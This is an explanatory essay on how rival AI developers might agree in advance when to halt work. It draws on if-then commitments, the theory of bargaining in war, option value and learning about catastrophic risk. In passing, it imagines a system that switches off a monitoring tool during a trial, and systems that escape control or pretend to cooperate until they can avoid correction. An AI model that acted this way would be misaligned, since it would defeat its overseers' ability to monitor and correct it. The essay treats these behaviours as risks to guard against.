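# Agreeing in Advance When to Stop AI Development

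## What a pre-agreed stopping point is

A pre-agreed stopping point is a condition under which rival AI developers, whether companies or states, have agreed in advance to halt or limit a specified kind of work. For example, they might agree that if any of their systems passes a certain test of skill at designing its own successor, all of them will stop training larger ones until outside inspectors accept a safety plan. The idea matters most when the rivals disagree about how dangerous further progress is, and when the most direct way to find out, building the next system, could itself cause a disaster.

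In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two months later, the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace for their own models, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

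Pacing is a broader idea than stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, uses the word to mean slowing the growth of AI's abilities enough for safety work to keep up, and says explicitly that this does not mean halting training. A pacing scheme could include a stopping point as one of its tools.

### Two developers, three chances to bargain

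Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are each about a year from finishing their next system. Alder's researchers estimate a one-in-five chance that it will escape human control, while Birch's estimate one in a thousand. Each side has read the other's arguments, and neither has changed its estimate. Alder's managers want both companies to stop, but Birch's see no reason to give up a year of revenue over a risk they consider remote.

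They could bargain now, before there is any evidence from the system itself. Birch will not accept a halt today, but it might accept one that takes effect only if the system shows an ability that both companies would find alarming. Birch's managers expect to pay for some tests but never have to halt, while Alder's managers expect the halt to come soon. Holden Karnofsky, who had been privately urging AI companies to make such promises, wrote in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that people who think a dangerous ability is imminent can sign the same conditional promise as people who think it will never arrive.

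This works only if the disagreement is about when the ability will appear. If Birch's researchers would not be concerned by a system that could design its own successor, Alder and Birch have no condition to write down. Broad agreement on the principle can hide that problem. *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for rival developers to pause together, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Alder and Birch could both agree with that statement. They would still have to settle which capabilities are dangerous enough, which is most of what they disagree about.

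Suppose they put off agreeing on a stopping point. Six months later, Birch has an early version of its system. It fails most of the tasks that would alarm the safety team if it passed them, but it passes two that nobody expected it to, and in one trial it switches off a monitoring tool. Alder's researchers say they predicted exactly this. Birch's engineers find a bug in the trial and blame it for the result. Birch is also clearly ahead by now, so a halt would take away its lead and save Alder from losing. Each company has a motive to interpret the results in its own favor, and each knows that the other does too.

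Evidence this ambiguous already exists. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it, and neither METR nor Anthropic's researchers were sure how to combine it. A competitor negotiating at that moment would be arguing over ambiguous results it could not inspect.

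The last chance to agree comes after decisive evidence. If the system has run safely for long enough to convince Alder, there is no longer a reason to stop. If it has done something so dangerous that Birch's own engineers want to shut it down, the two companies should agree easily, unless the damage has left them unable to.

If Alder and Birch make a deal at the first of these moments, it is an ex ante agreement, meaning that they make it before they learn the facts that would decide who gains from it. Fire insurance works the same way. Householders and insurers can agree on a price while nobody knows whose house will burn, but no insurer would sell the policy after the fire. For AI developers, the deciding facts include how dangerous the next system is and who will be ahead when they can see that the line is near.

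A short post on the forum LessWrong, *retroactive if then commitments*, tries to recreate the early moment after it has passed. It imagines a promise that someone might have written in 2020, to pause if AI showed what looks like deceptive or misaligned behavior. It argues that models have since done this, or nearly, and that companies should now act as though they had signed the promise. The post works to some extent as a reminder of how far standards can drift, but it fails as a bargain because anyone drafting the 2020 promise today already knows what the systems have done and which companies it would stop.

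### Frontier models, computation and tests

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as the ones behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. They get their abilities from training rather than from code that engineers write line by line. A developer starts with a very large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In the first stage, pretraining, a computer adjusts the weights until the network is good at predicting text from an enormous collection of documents. The second stage, reinforcement learning, rewards the model for doing tasks well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes this as the stage that teaches a model to write code, solve science problems and be a helpful and honest assistant, among other things. For practical purposes the finished weights are the model, and anyone with a copy of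 them and enough computers can run it.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It accounts for a large part of the cost of training because it requires specialised chips and a lot of electricity. But compute is only one input, so two developers who use the same amount may end up with models of quite different ability.

A model's abilities emerge from training and nobody designs them individually, so a developer has to find out afterwards what the model can do. A test of what a model can do is called a capability evaluation. It might be a set of exam questions, a programming job that the model must finish alone, or an experiment in which people attempt a task with and without the model's help. Testers may underestimate a model if they give it poor instructions or too few tools, or overestimate it if it has memorised similar problems from its training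 text. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure.

### The if-then commitment

A stopping point is usually built from if-then commitments, which Karnofsky's Carnegie paper explains for newcomers. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have stated protections in place if an AI model reaches a stated capability, and to delay release or further development if the protections are not ready. The level of ability in the "if" part is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire.

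Karnofsky works through one case in detail, in which a model could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. This would greatly increase the number of people able to make such weapons. The threshold is reached when a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Karnofsky has in mind someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, and no deep expertise in the subject.

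Once a model has that ability, its developer must meet two requirements. It may offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and it may store the model only where a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. The first requirement is useless without the second, because someone who steals the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. A developer that cannot meet both requirements should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, this probably means pausing further development once there are signs that the threshold is near.

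It is harder to tell when a model has reached the threshold. The ideal test would give some novices the model and others only search engines and textbooks, then count how many in each group built a working weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky lists substitutes in descending order of realism. Volunteers could attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen. A human expert could play a future model, answering novices' questions over chat, and the transcripts could later supply test questions for real models. The simplest test to run is a set of plain questions in chemistry and biology. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold.

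Doing well on these tests proves much less, because it may only mean that the model knows some biology. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer, so that the "then" part takes effect when the tests suggest the dangerous ability is close, without waiting for proof that it is present.

This is why the threshold must be distinguished from the trigger, the observable measurement or event that counts as reaching the stopping point. In the weapons case, the threshold concerns what a novice could achieve with the model's help, which nobody can observe directly. The trigger might be a score on the biology questions equal to that of a person working without AI. Two rivals can agree on the threshold and still disagree about the trigger. The parties choose both, but they can only estimate the danger level, the point at which catastrophe becomes a serious possibility.

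Weapons advice is a fairly easy case for the method because the harm is easy to picture and people know roughly how to protect against it, with refusals that hold up under pressure and good security for the model's weights. For a system that might slip out of its developers' control, it is much less clear what the "then" part of the commitment should require. Karnofsky also concedes that the method suits sudden, preventable catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents.

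### The parts of a stopping point

Whoever writes the clause has five things to settle:

- The indicator is what the parties watch, such as a test score or the amount of training compute.
- The level is the value of the indicator at which the clause takes effect.
- The judge is the person or body whose finding settles whether a system has reached that level.
- The response is what the parties must then do, and to which kinds of work.
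- The restart condition is what must be true before that work may resume.

The indicator and the level make up the trigger. If the agreement leaves out any of the five, the parties will have to bargain over it later, when they are least likely to agree.

Many public statements sound like stopping points but lack most of the parts. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable because he believes AI can be built safely, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". That statement includes a response but no indicator or level that would trigger it. Anthropic is the only judge, and Amodei doesn't say what would let it start again.

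OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, makes a more complete proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). He wants "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they reach a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior. The proposal has an indicator, a response, and a place for a restart condition, but it leaves the industry to set the first limit and choose who would rule that a developer had reached it.

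### Three kinds of promise

The same clause can bind a developer in quite different ways, depending on who has promised what to whom.

A company can make the promise alone. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes an experimental rule that Anthropic adopted in November 2026. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The rule applies regardless of what OpenAI or Google does. It is also quick to adopt, because the company can define the halt in terms of its own teams and projects. But the company can also change the rule, and its competitors don't have to wait. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities in the long run.

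A company can instead make its promise depend on what its rivals do. The simplest version is "We will stop if you stop." Karnofsky suggests a looser version for early commitments, with an escape clause that releases a developer from its promise if someone who has made no such promise is close to building a more capable model.

The blogger Scott Alexander, in a post against unilateral pauses, argued roughly that a conditional promise to stop must be easier to obtain than an outright halt because it asks for less. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, disagrees. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to judge from the outside whether its rivals have really stopped, and then risk its business on that judgment. The evidence is ambiguous, and Irving doubts that companies tend to act on such evidence. Irving would rather have one company stop first, move its staff to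 safety research and products, and resume training if nobody follows. Irving seems right that the conditional promise has a difficulty that is easy to miss. But the company that stops first must make the same judgment about its rivals when it decides whether to resume, and by then it has fallen somewhat behind.

The remaining kind is a binding agreement, in which each rival owes the halt to the others and an outside authority, such as a court or a regulator, can penalise one that carries on. The case for it starts from the prisoner's dilemma in game theory, where each side does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had both held back. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* applies the label to the AI companies. A penalty makes pressing ahead less attractive, but competing companies cannot simply arrange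 one among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. He treats coordination with authoritarian governments as a further step, with its own problem of verifying compliance. A law that imposes the same limit on every developer in a country would have much the same effect as a contract between them, but it would not cover developers abroad.

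Readers can easily disagree about which kind a proposal is. Pachocki asks for an industry standard. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the same idea as limits that laboratories could adopt individually, which would make it a set of separate promises with the same number. The difference affects how the limit is measured. A company that binds only itself may use any measure it likes, but a common measure puts some companies at a disadvantage. As Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive measure of perplexity per token would put Anthropic closer to any limit before either company had trained anything new.

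## How fighting settles disagreements in war, and what building settles about AI

Political scientists have studied a deadlock like Alder and Birch's in war. Two governments disagree about which of them would win, neither can persuade the other, and they fight until the results have changed enough minds for them to make peace. If building AI systems resolved disagreements in the same way, Alder and Birch could keep building until the results brought them to agree, and they would have little need for an agreement in advance.

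### Why governments fight when a deal would cost less

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments fight when they could settle instead. War destroys lives and money, so both governments would have done better to agree at the beginning to whatever settlement they reach at the end. A government's belief that it will gain by fighting is therefore not enough to explain a war. We also need to know why the two sides didn't reach that settlement without fighting.

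Suppose two states, A and B, dispute territory worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes all of it, and the war costs each of them 0.1. A has a 60% chance of winning, so on average fighting leaves A with 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and B with 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. A should accept any share above 0.5, and B any share above 0.3. Both therefore do better than fighting under any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7, and these divisions make up the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs are cA and cB, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB. Its width is the sum of the two costs, so as long as war costs something, there are deals that both sides would prefer to it.

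The result assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that they can divide whatever they are fighting over. Some things can't be divided, such as a throne, but Fearon thinks states can usually compensate the side that goes without, either with money or with concessions on something else. The United States, for example, paid France for Louisiana and Russia for Alaska.

Now suppose A's generals put its chance of winning at 80%, while B's generals put A's chance at 50%. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war and demands at least that much. B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and will concede at most 0.6, so no division satisfies both. In general, a deal exists only when the gap between the two estimates is smaller than the combined cost of the war. Here the gap is 0.3 and the cost is 0.2. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, whom Fearon quotes, wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations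 disagree on their relative strength."

Fearon thinks this explanation is incomplete. The game theorist John Harsanyi had argued that two rational people with the same information should arrive at the same estimate. So if A and B disagree, at least one of them must have private information, such as the true condition of its army. Both would gain by sharing what they know, because they could then see the bargaining range again. But each also has a reason to mislead the other. A state may get better terms by exaggerating its strength, and it may lose its advantage if it reveals how it expects to win.

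Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how far its own army had improved over the previous decade. It offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria and got very little in return. The Japanese government could not convince Russia by announcing that its army was good, because the Russians would have expected it to say so whether or not it was true.

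Honest warnings fail for the same reason. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. This was true, but German leaders expected some bluster from St Petersburg whether or not Russia meant to fight, and the warning had little effect on them. (Fearon's other main explanation for war, that neither side can trust the other to keep a deal, would remain even if they shared everything they knew.)

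### How battles bring the estimates together

Wagner (2000) points out in *Bargaining and War* that nearly all wars end because the states fighting them agree to stop, not because one of them can no longer fight. He concludes that war is itself part of the bargaining. Unlike diplomacy, battles give the two sides evidence that neither can easily fake.

For example, suppose A and B each hold their estimate of A's chances as firmly as if they had watched ten battles. A's estimate corresponds to A winning eight of the ten, and B's to A winning five. For simplicity, assume A's chance of winning a battle is also its chance of winning the war. The two armies now fight ten real battles, and A wins six. A's tally becomes 14 wins in 20, so its estimate falls to 70%. B's tally becomes 11 wins for A in 20, so its estimate rises to 55%. If each side would still lose 0.1 by fighting on, A now demands at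 least 0.6 and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can make a deal again.

The two sides could have made a deal sooner. The gap between their estimates is 3 divided by the length of each tally, whoever wins the battles, and it drops below 0.2 after the sixth battle. In this example, a deal becomes possible once the two sides have fought enough battles, and the results determine only who gets the better terms.

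Real negotiators also learn from each other's offers. Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, models a war in which two states take turns making proposals and fight a battle after each refusal. One state knows how strong it is. The other thinks its enemy might be weak, moderately strong or very strong, and updates those odds after every battle. It also learns from which offers the enemy refuses, and these usually reveal more than the battles do, because a weak state would lose too much by holding out for long. Fighting stops being useful once the two sides agree closely enough on how likely the various outcomes are, even if they don't agree on who would eventually win. Slantchev calls this the principle of convergence.

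Slantchev (2006), in a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, reworked the model's proof after Yoji Sekiya pointed out a mistake in it. The exact sequence of offers no longer holds, but the uninformed state can still test its enemy with offers that only a weaker enemy would accept. The broader idea doesn't depend on this model, since Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner reached a similar result in 2002 with a model in which each battle also uses up limited resources, so that fighting changes the balance of power while revealing it.

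### What happened in real wars

The evidence from real wars is mixed. *Settling It on the Field* (Ramsay, 2008) used US Army records of twentieth-century battles to test several theories of how wars end. If battles steadily correct each side's overconfidence, peace should become more likely as the days of fighting add up. Ramsay found this pattern only over the first 30 or 40 days of battle. After that, the chance of peace fell for a long stretch, then rose again among the longest wars, probably because one side was exhausted.

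Ramsay takes this as evidence that some states enter a war pretending to care more about the dispute than they do, then settle early once somebody calls their bluff. On this reading, the wars that continue are between states that would have fought even if they had understood each other perfectly. Unexpectedly large victories had no clear effect on whether a war ended. The records leave out naval battles and mostly cover wars involving Western powers or Israel, so they are not a complete test.

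*Learning from the Battlefield* (Weisiger 2016) finds more support for learning, using data on when soldiers died in a much wider set of wars between states. States were more likely to settle after more extensive fighting, and more willing to make concessions when their results had worsened. Short bursts of intense fighting did not have this effect. Sometimes the leader who started the war never changed course, and peace came after a successor with no political ties to that leader took over.

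In *Words of War*, Eric Min tracks fighting and negotiation day by day in wars from 1823 to 2003. Talks were more likely to end a war if recent battles had clearly favoured one side. Before 1945, such battles also made talks more likely to begin. Since then, outside governments and international bodies have pushed enemies into talks much more often, regardless of how the fighting is going, and many of those talks have failed.

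The theory also fits long stretches of war badly. Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, writes that in virtually all wars the two sides fight for significant periods without exchanging serious offers. Weisiger, in *Logics of War*, found that leaders who go to war expecting an easy victory usually learn their mistake quickly and with fairly few casualties. Weisiger traces the most destructive wars to distrust of the enemy's intentions instead. Fighting seems reasonably good at correcting mistakes about strength, but many wars continue for other reasons.

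### What building can reveal

Alder and Birch disagree about whether the next system can be controlled. They may also disagree about which company will be ahead in a year, which is a separate question.

The disagreement about who will be ahead is much like the one between A and B. If each company expects to have the stronger model, each will want generous terms before it stops, such as permission to finish its current model, and it may be impossible to satisfy both. Each company knows things about its unreleased models that its rival doesn't, and has reasons to misrepresent them, perhaps by exaggerating their abilities to investors and playing them down to regulators. If both companies finish and release their models, customers and outside testers can compare the two, and at least one company will have to lower its expectations.

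A release is a weaker test than a battle, however, because the developer chooses what to release and when, and can keep its best model for internal use. The developer also decides how much to learn about a model when it sets the testing budget, much as states decide how much to spend on learning their own military strength. In a 2026 working paper on war, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa point out that states therefore partly create the private information that causes trouble.

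The disagreement about control is different because neither company privately knows the answer. This shared uncertainty doesn't prevent a deal on its own. In Slantchev's model, when both states know the odds of winning a battle, they settle immediately, even though nobody can predict how any battle will go.

The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose each company values a controllable next system at 10 and a loss of control at −200, whichever of them causes it. If both think that building carries a 10% risk of losing control, building is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 to each, and both would rather stop. If both put the risk at 1%, building is worth 7.9 to each, and both would rather continue. In either case they know equally little about the system, but they agree on what to do because they agree on the odds. With these values, building stops being worthwhile at a risk of just under 5%.

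But Alder's estimate is one in five, and Birch's is one in a thousand. Building is worth −32 by Alder's estimate and about 9.8 by Birch's. Each company has read the other's arguments, so exchanging more documents will probably not help. Fearon accepts that experts with the same facts may reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, but he counts this as a limit on their rationality, so the two companies are not fully rational in his strict sense.

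In 2004, Alastair Smith and Allan Stam built a theory of war around this kind of disagreement. In their model, the two sides start with different prior beliefs, meaning different estimates before the evidence comes in. They can disagree this way even when neither is keeping a secret, and then only events can bring their estimates together. Ramsay's results count against the model as an explanation of why wars end, but it still describes Alder and Birch better than a theory of hidden information does, because they disagree about what the known facts imply.

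The companies can still reach a deal when their beliefs differ. On these numbers, Alder would give up as much as 32 to stop the work, and Birch would accept anything above 9.8. But Alder would have to pay Birch roughly everything Birch hoped to gain from its next system. If both companies simply stopped, without any payment, Birch would get nothing it wants.

Alder and Birch could try to resolve their disagreement by learning from experience, as A and B did over six battles. If Alder held its estimate as firmly as someone who has seen two systems out of ten escape, it would need to watch 33 more systems in a row run safely before its estimate fell low enough for it to want to build. Even 33 is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that each safe system is equally good evidence about the next, more capable one. An escape would change Birch's mind much faster, but by then it might be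 too late to use the lesson.

### Would faster development make things clearer?

There is a serious argument that slowing down makes all this worse. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree with one another about the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. Definitions vary, but AGI is roughly a system that can match people across a very wide range of intellectual work.

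Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the approach to AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. The political scientist Robert Jervis called this kind of problem a security dilemma. A state that arms for its own protection can look as though it is preparing to attack, so its rival arms as well. AI makes this harder to manage because a rival can't count progress in data, code and private computing centres as it might count missiles. Kreps compares the approach to AGI to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

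The bargaining range makes this argument stronger. While two rivals hold very different estimates of their relative strength, there may be no deal that both would accept, and either might decide to strike before it falls behind. Slower development makes that period longer and could fill it with partly capable systems that governments build in secret, each with its own unpredictable failures. Kreps would rather get through this period quickly, with enough openness for governments and companies to follow each other's test results and computing power. AGI might then help leaders forecast how an adversary would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid the misreadings that turn crises into wars.

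Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy in the same volume, thinks the pace itself is the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allowed them to relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months, but by 2025 they were reporting outside tests that lasted a few days to a few weeks. Governments would also have little time. The Cold War became fairly stable only after years of diplomacy and strategic thinking, whereas advances in AI could change a country's position within weeks or months. A government that saw its rival about to pull ahead might have even more reason to attack.

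Kreps and Brundage also differ in their forecasts. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would be better and cheaper than people at almost every economically valuable task done on a computer. If Brundage is closer to the truth, the period of ambiguity that Kreps wants to shorten is already short, and hurrying through it would gain little.

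Kreps's case also seems to rest more on openness than on speed. Rivals that publish test results and let others track their computing power can see who is ahead whether progress is fast or slow. If they keep these things secret, faster progress makes everyone's estimates go out of date sooner. Some will want secrecy. In Slantchev's model, a weak state gets better terms when its enemy is unsure how strong it is, and a developer that has fallen behind would have the same reason to hide that. Kreps recognises that a government that opens up alone could lose by it, and hopes for small, verifiable steps.

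Building AI, however quickly, would not settle some questions about relative strength. In a chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon doubts that AGI would enable a state to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, partly because nobody could test the plan in the real world. Two governments could disagree indefinitely about whether such an attack would work.

More importantly, the clarity Kreps describes is mostly about rivals. Kreps also discusses systems that produce false outputs, and suggests that armed forces test for known faults and agree on how to respond to them. This would help with a system that makes mistakes, but much less with one that behaves well until it can avoid correction. Brundage observes that the best argument for the safety of 2025's AI systems was that they were not clever enough to do much harm. A good safety record that depends on limited ability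 is little evidence that the systems can be controlled, and it stops being reassuring just as they become capable enough for control to matter.

### Where the comparison with war fails

The most basic difference is in what each side considers wasteful. A and B both know that fighting is wasteful, which guarantees them a bargaining range. Birch expects its next system to make money, so it considers the halt wasteful. The risk of losing control might make a halt attractive to both companies, but they disagree about that risk. Fearon's proof that a deal exists therefore doesn't apply to them.

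Alder and Birch would also be trying to learn about a risk that their own work keeps changing. In Slantchev's model, the chance of winning a battle stays the same throughout the war, so each battle gives more evidence about the same two armies. But each new AI system is different from the last, and the differences that make it worth building may also make it harder to control.

After a battle, the winner can ask for more, and the loser has reason to concede it. But if an AI company loses control of its system, both it and its rival may suffer, and neither gains bargaining power.

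One part of the theory of war still applies. A and B could make peace without agreeing on A's chances, so long as their estimates were close enough. Similarly, Alder and Birch would both choose to stop even if Alder put the risk at 20% and Birch put it at 6%. Birch's estimate has to rise from a tenth of a percent to about 5%, and evidence well short of a catastrophe might raise it that far.

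## When the lesson may arrive with the catastrophe

Birch's managers might change their minds if an early version of their system alarmed them without doing lasting harm. Whether Alder can safely wait for that depends on the kind of risk the two companies face. A one-shot risk may leave no chance to correct the mistake after it first occurs. Permanent loss of human control over a system is an example, because nobody could recall the system and do better next time, as a company can with a faulty product.

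The physicists who built the atomic bomb thought they might be facing such a risk. As Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) recount in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Edward Teller suggested in 1942 that a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans and destroy all complex life. Teller's calculations were flawed, but some physicists kept worrying until the first test in 1945. They tested the bomb anyway, partly because the United States feared that Germany was building one too.

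### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the value of waiting by thinking about land. Suppose a government can build a dam, worth 60, in a wild valley. The untouched valley is worth either 100 or nothing, with even odds, so it is worth 50 on average and the government should build. Now suppose a survey will establish the valley's true value within a year. If the government waits, half the time it will learn that the valley is worth 100 and keep it, and half the time it will build the dam a year late. Waiting is worth 80 on average, less any loss from the delay.

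The extra 20 comes entirely from being able to act on the survey, which is useless once the valley is flooded. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher identified it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. As Graham-Tomasi (1993) explains in *Quasi-Option Value*, the benefit doesn't depend on any dislike of risk, so even a government that cares only about average outcomes should count it.

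Even so, the government should sometimes build at once. If the dam were worth 90, waiting would be worth 95, but a delay that cost 10 would reduce that to 85, making it better to build now. *Quasi-option value* (1987), a reply to critics of Arrow and Fisher, attributes part of the dispute to confusion between the value of keeping the option and the overall benefit of preserving the land, which can be negative.

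The survey must also be able to change the decision. If the valley could be worth at most 40, the government would build whatever the survey found. Similarly, two AI developers who would keep training whatever a safety test showed gain nothing by waiting for the result.

The original result covers choices that are all or nothing, or whose benefits rise in a straight line. In 1980, Larry Epstein showed that in other cases the prospect of learning can justify either a smaller or a larger initial commitment. One of Epstein's examples is a firm that must buy machines before it knows what price its goods will fetch, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, the firm should buy fewer machines than it would if it expected to learn nothing. If they can't, it should buy more, because it will need the machines to profit from a high price.

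Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, reply that the smallest investment isn't always the most flexible one. They conclude that the prospect of learning usually moves people toward the choice that leaves them the most freedom later. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it can fail to do so when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

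Halting training is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the simple result is a reasonable guide. Epstein's caution matters more for decisions about how much to invest. For example, a developer that expects to learn soon whether its next system is safe might sensibly buy more computers now, since it could use them for either training or safety research.

### When only acting teaches

The survey is an example of passive learning, in which people find out what they need to know by waiting. In active learning, they find out only by doing the thing they are unsure about. Miller and Lad (1984) pointed out in *Flexibility, learning, and irreversibility in environmental decisions* that how much people learn may depend on how much they develop. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil under a wilderness, which nobody can learn much about without drilling.

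This can reverse the argument for waiting. A government that waits without drilling bears the cost of delay and learns nothing, so the prospect of learning favors some development now. But the 1987 reply found that the value of keeping options open was "surprisingly robust" to different assumptions about learning, and Graham-Tomasi notes that people can often learn more by conserving a resource than by using it. For example, biologists can't study a forest's species after the forest has been cut down.

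An exploratory well also damages only a small part of the wilderness. The government can drill one, look at the result and leave the rest alone. AI developers can do something similar by training a small model or running a new one under tight restrictions. But if they can learn what they need only from a full-strength system, the test may be as dangerous as going ahead with full development.

### How little survival proves

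Suppose two hypotheses about the next step in AI development are equally likely. The step has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe under one hypothesis and a 2% chance under the other, so the average risk of taking it is 16%.

If nothing goes wrong, everyone will feel safer, but they shouldn't feel much safer. A safe outcome had a 70% chance under the first hypothesis and a 98% chance under the second. The probability of the first hypothesis, under which the risk was 30%, therefore falls from 50% to 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.98), or about 42%. Averaged across both hypotheses, the risk of taking an identical second step is still nearly 14%.

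A catastrophe would have raised that belief to 94%, probably too late to help. Suppose the developers decide to keep going until belief in the higher figure falls below 5%. They will need nine safe steps in a row, and have only a 44% chance of getting them. If all nine are safe, they may conclude that the risk was always small.

Real steps can also end in near misses, which can make experience much more informative. Suppose the dangerous hypothesis also implies a 50% chance of an alarming but survivable incident at each step, compared with 8% under the safer one. An uneventful step now has a 20% chance under the dangerous hypothesis and a 90% chance under the safer one, so it lowers the probability of the dangerous hypothesis from 50% to 18%. An incident raises it to 86%. Developers would learn much faster, but the first step would still carry a 16% risk of catastrophe, and a near miss would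 help only if they acted on it.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A simple rule puts these considerations together. It is an illustration rather than a way of calculating policy. Stopping pays when

s × p × (1 − q) × L

is greater than the cost of delay, where:

- p is the chance that continuing is dangerous.
- q is the chance that, if it is, a survivable warning comes first and both sides heed it.
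- s is the chance that a pause yields the missing answer, such as a reliable way to tell whether a system is only pretending to cooperate.
- L is the loss if the catastrophe happens.

Setting p at 0.1 is in line with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which states that many experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at around 10%. If s is 0.5 and L is 100, a pause gains 1 when q is 0.8 and only 0.1 when q is 0.98. If the loss from delay is 0.5, two developers who hold these different values of q but agree about everything else will disagree about whether to stop, even though both think a warning would probably save them.

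For q to be high, a warning has to come and both sides have to respond to it. Someone who is 98% sure that a warning would come, but only 82% sure that both sides would heed it, should set q at about 0.8. The value of s depends on passive learning. If the answer can come only from the next system, s is zero and a pause gains nothing.

The result also depends heavily on L. Someone who sets L at 10,000, because extinction would deprive all future generations of their lives, gets a gain of 10 even when q is 0.98. That person should accept a delay that sacrifices a great deal, but a rival who counts only people alive today may not agree. The rule also leaves out any danger that the pause itself creates, such as giving a less careful developer the lead, so anyone using it would have to include that danger in the cost of delay.

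### How rivalry erodes the value of waiting

How much a state loses by waiting depends on what its rival does in the meantime. Stafford and colleagues study this with a model of two states competing to be the first to use a risky technology successfully. Each state's knowledge ranges from level 1 to level 3 and has a fixed chance of rising one level after each round. In each round, a state can wait or deploy any version that its knowledge allows. A more powerful version is more likely to win the contest, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At level 3, a state can deploy the technology with no risk.

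Each state loses 1 if there is a disaster and e if the other state wins the contest, where e is a number between 0 and 1 called the enmity between the two states. Because e is less than 1, both would rather lose the contest than suffer a disaster. The model's assumptions also favor waiting, since states learn to make the technology safe without having to deploy it.

Even so, they often don't wait. Suppose both states are at level 2, waiting for level 3. Each has an even chance of getting there first, so each expects to lose e/2. One of them could instead deploy a basic version now, with a 1% risk of disaster and a one-in-eight chance of ending the contest one way or the other. This is worth doing if one-eighth of e/2 is more than 0.01, so e must be above 0.16. With these numbers, both states will wait for full safety only if losing is at most 16% as bad as the disaster.

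A state that has fallen behind can be more dangerous still. In one of the model's numerical examples, a laggard at level 1 runs an 11% risk of disaster if it deploys the best version it has. If it first caught up with a leader at level 2, it could deploy an equally powerful version with a risk of only 1%. When enmity is high and its current version has a good enough chance of winning, the laggard deploys without waiting to catch up. The leader may then take more risks too, to end the contest before the laggard causes a disaster. When enmity is moderate or the laggard has little chance of winning, it holds back, and a close race is riskier than an uneven one.

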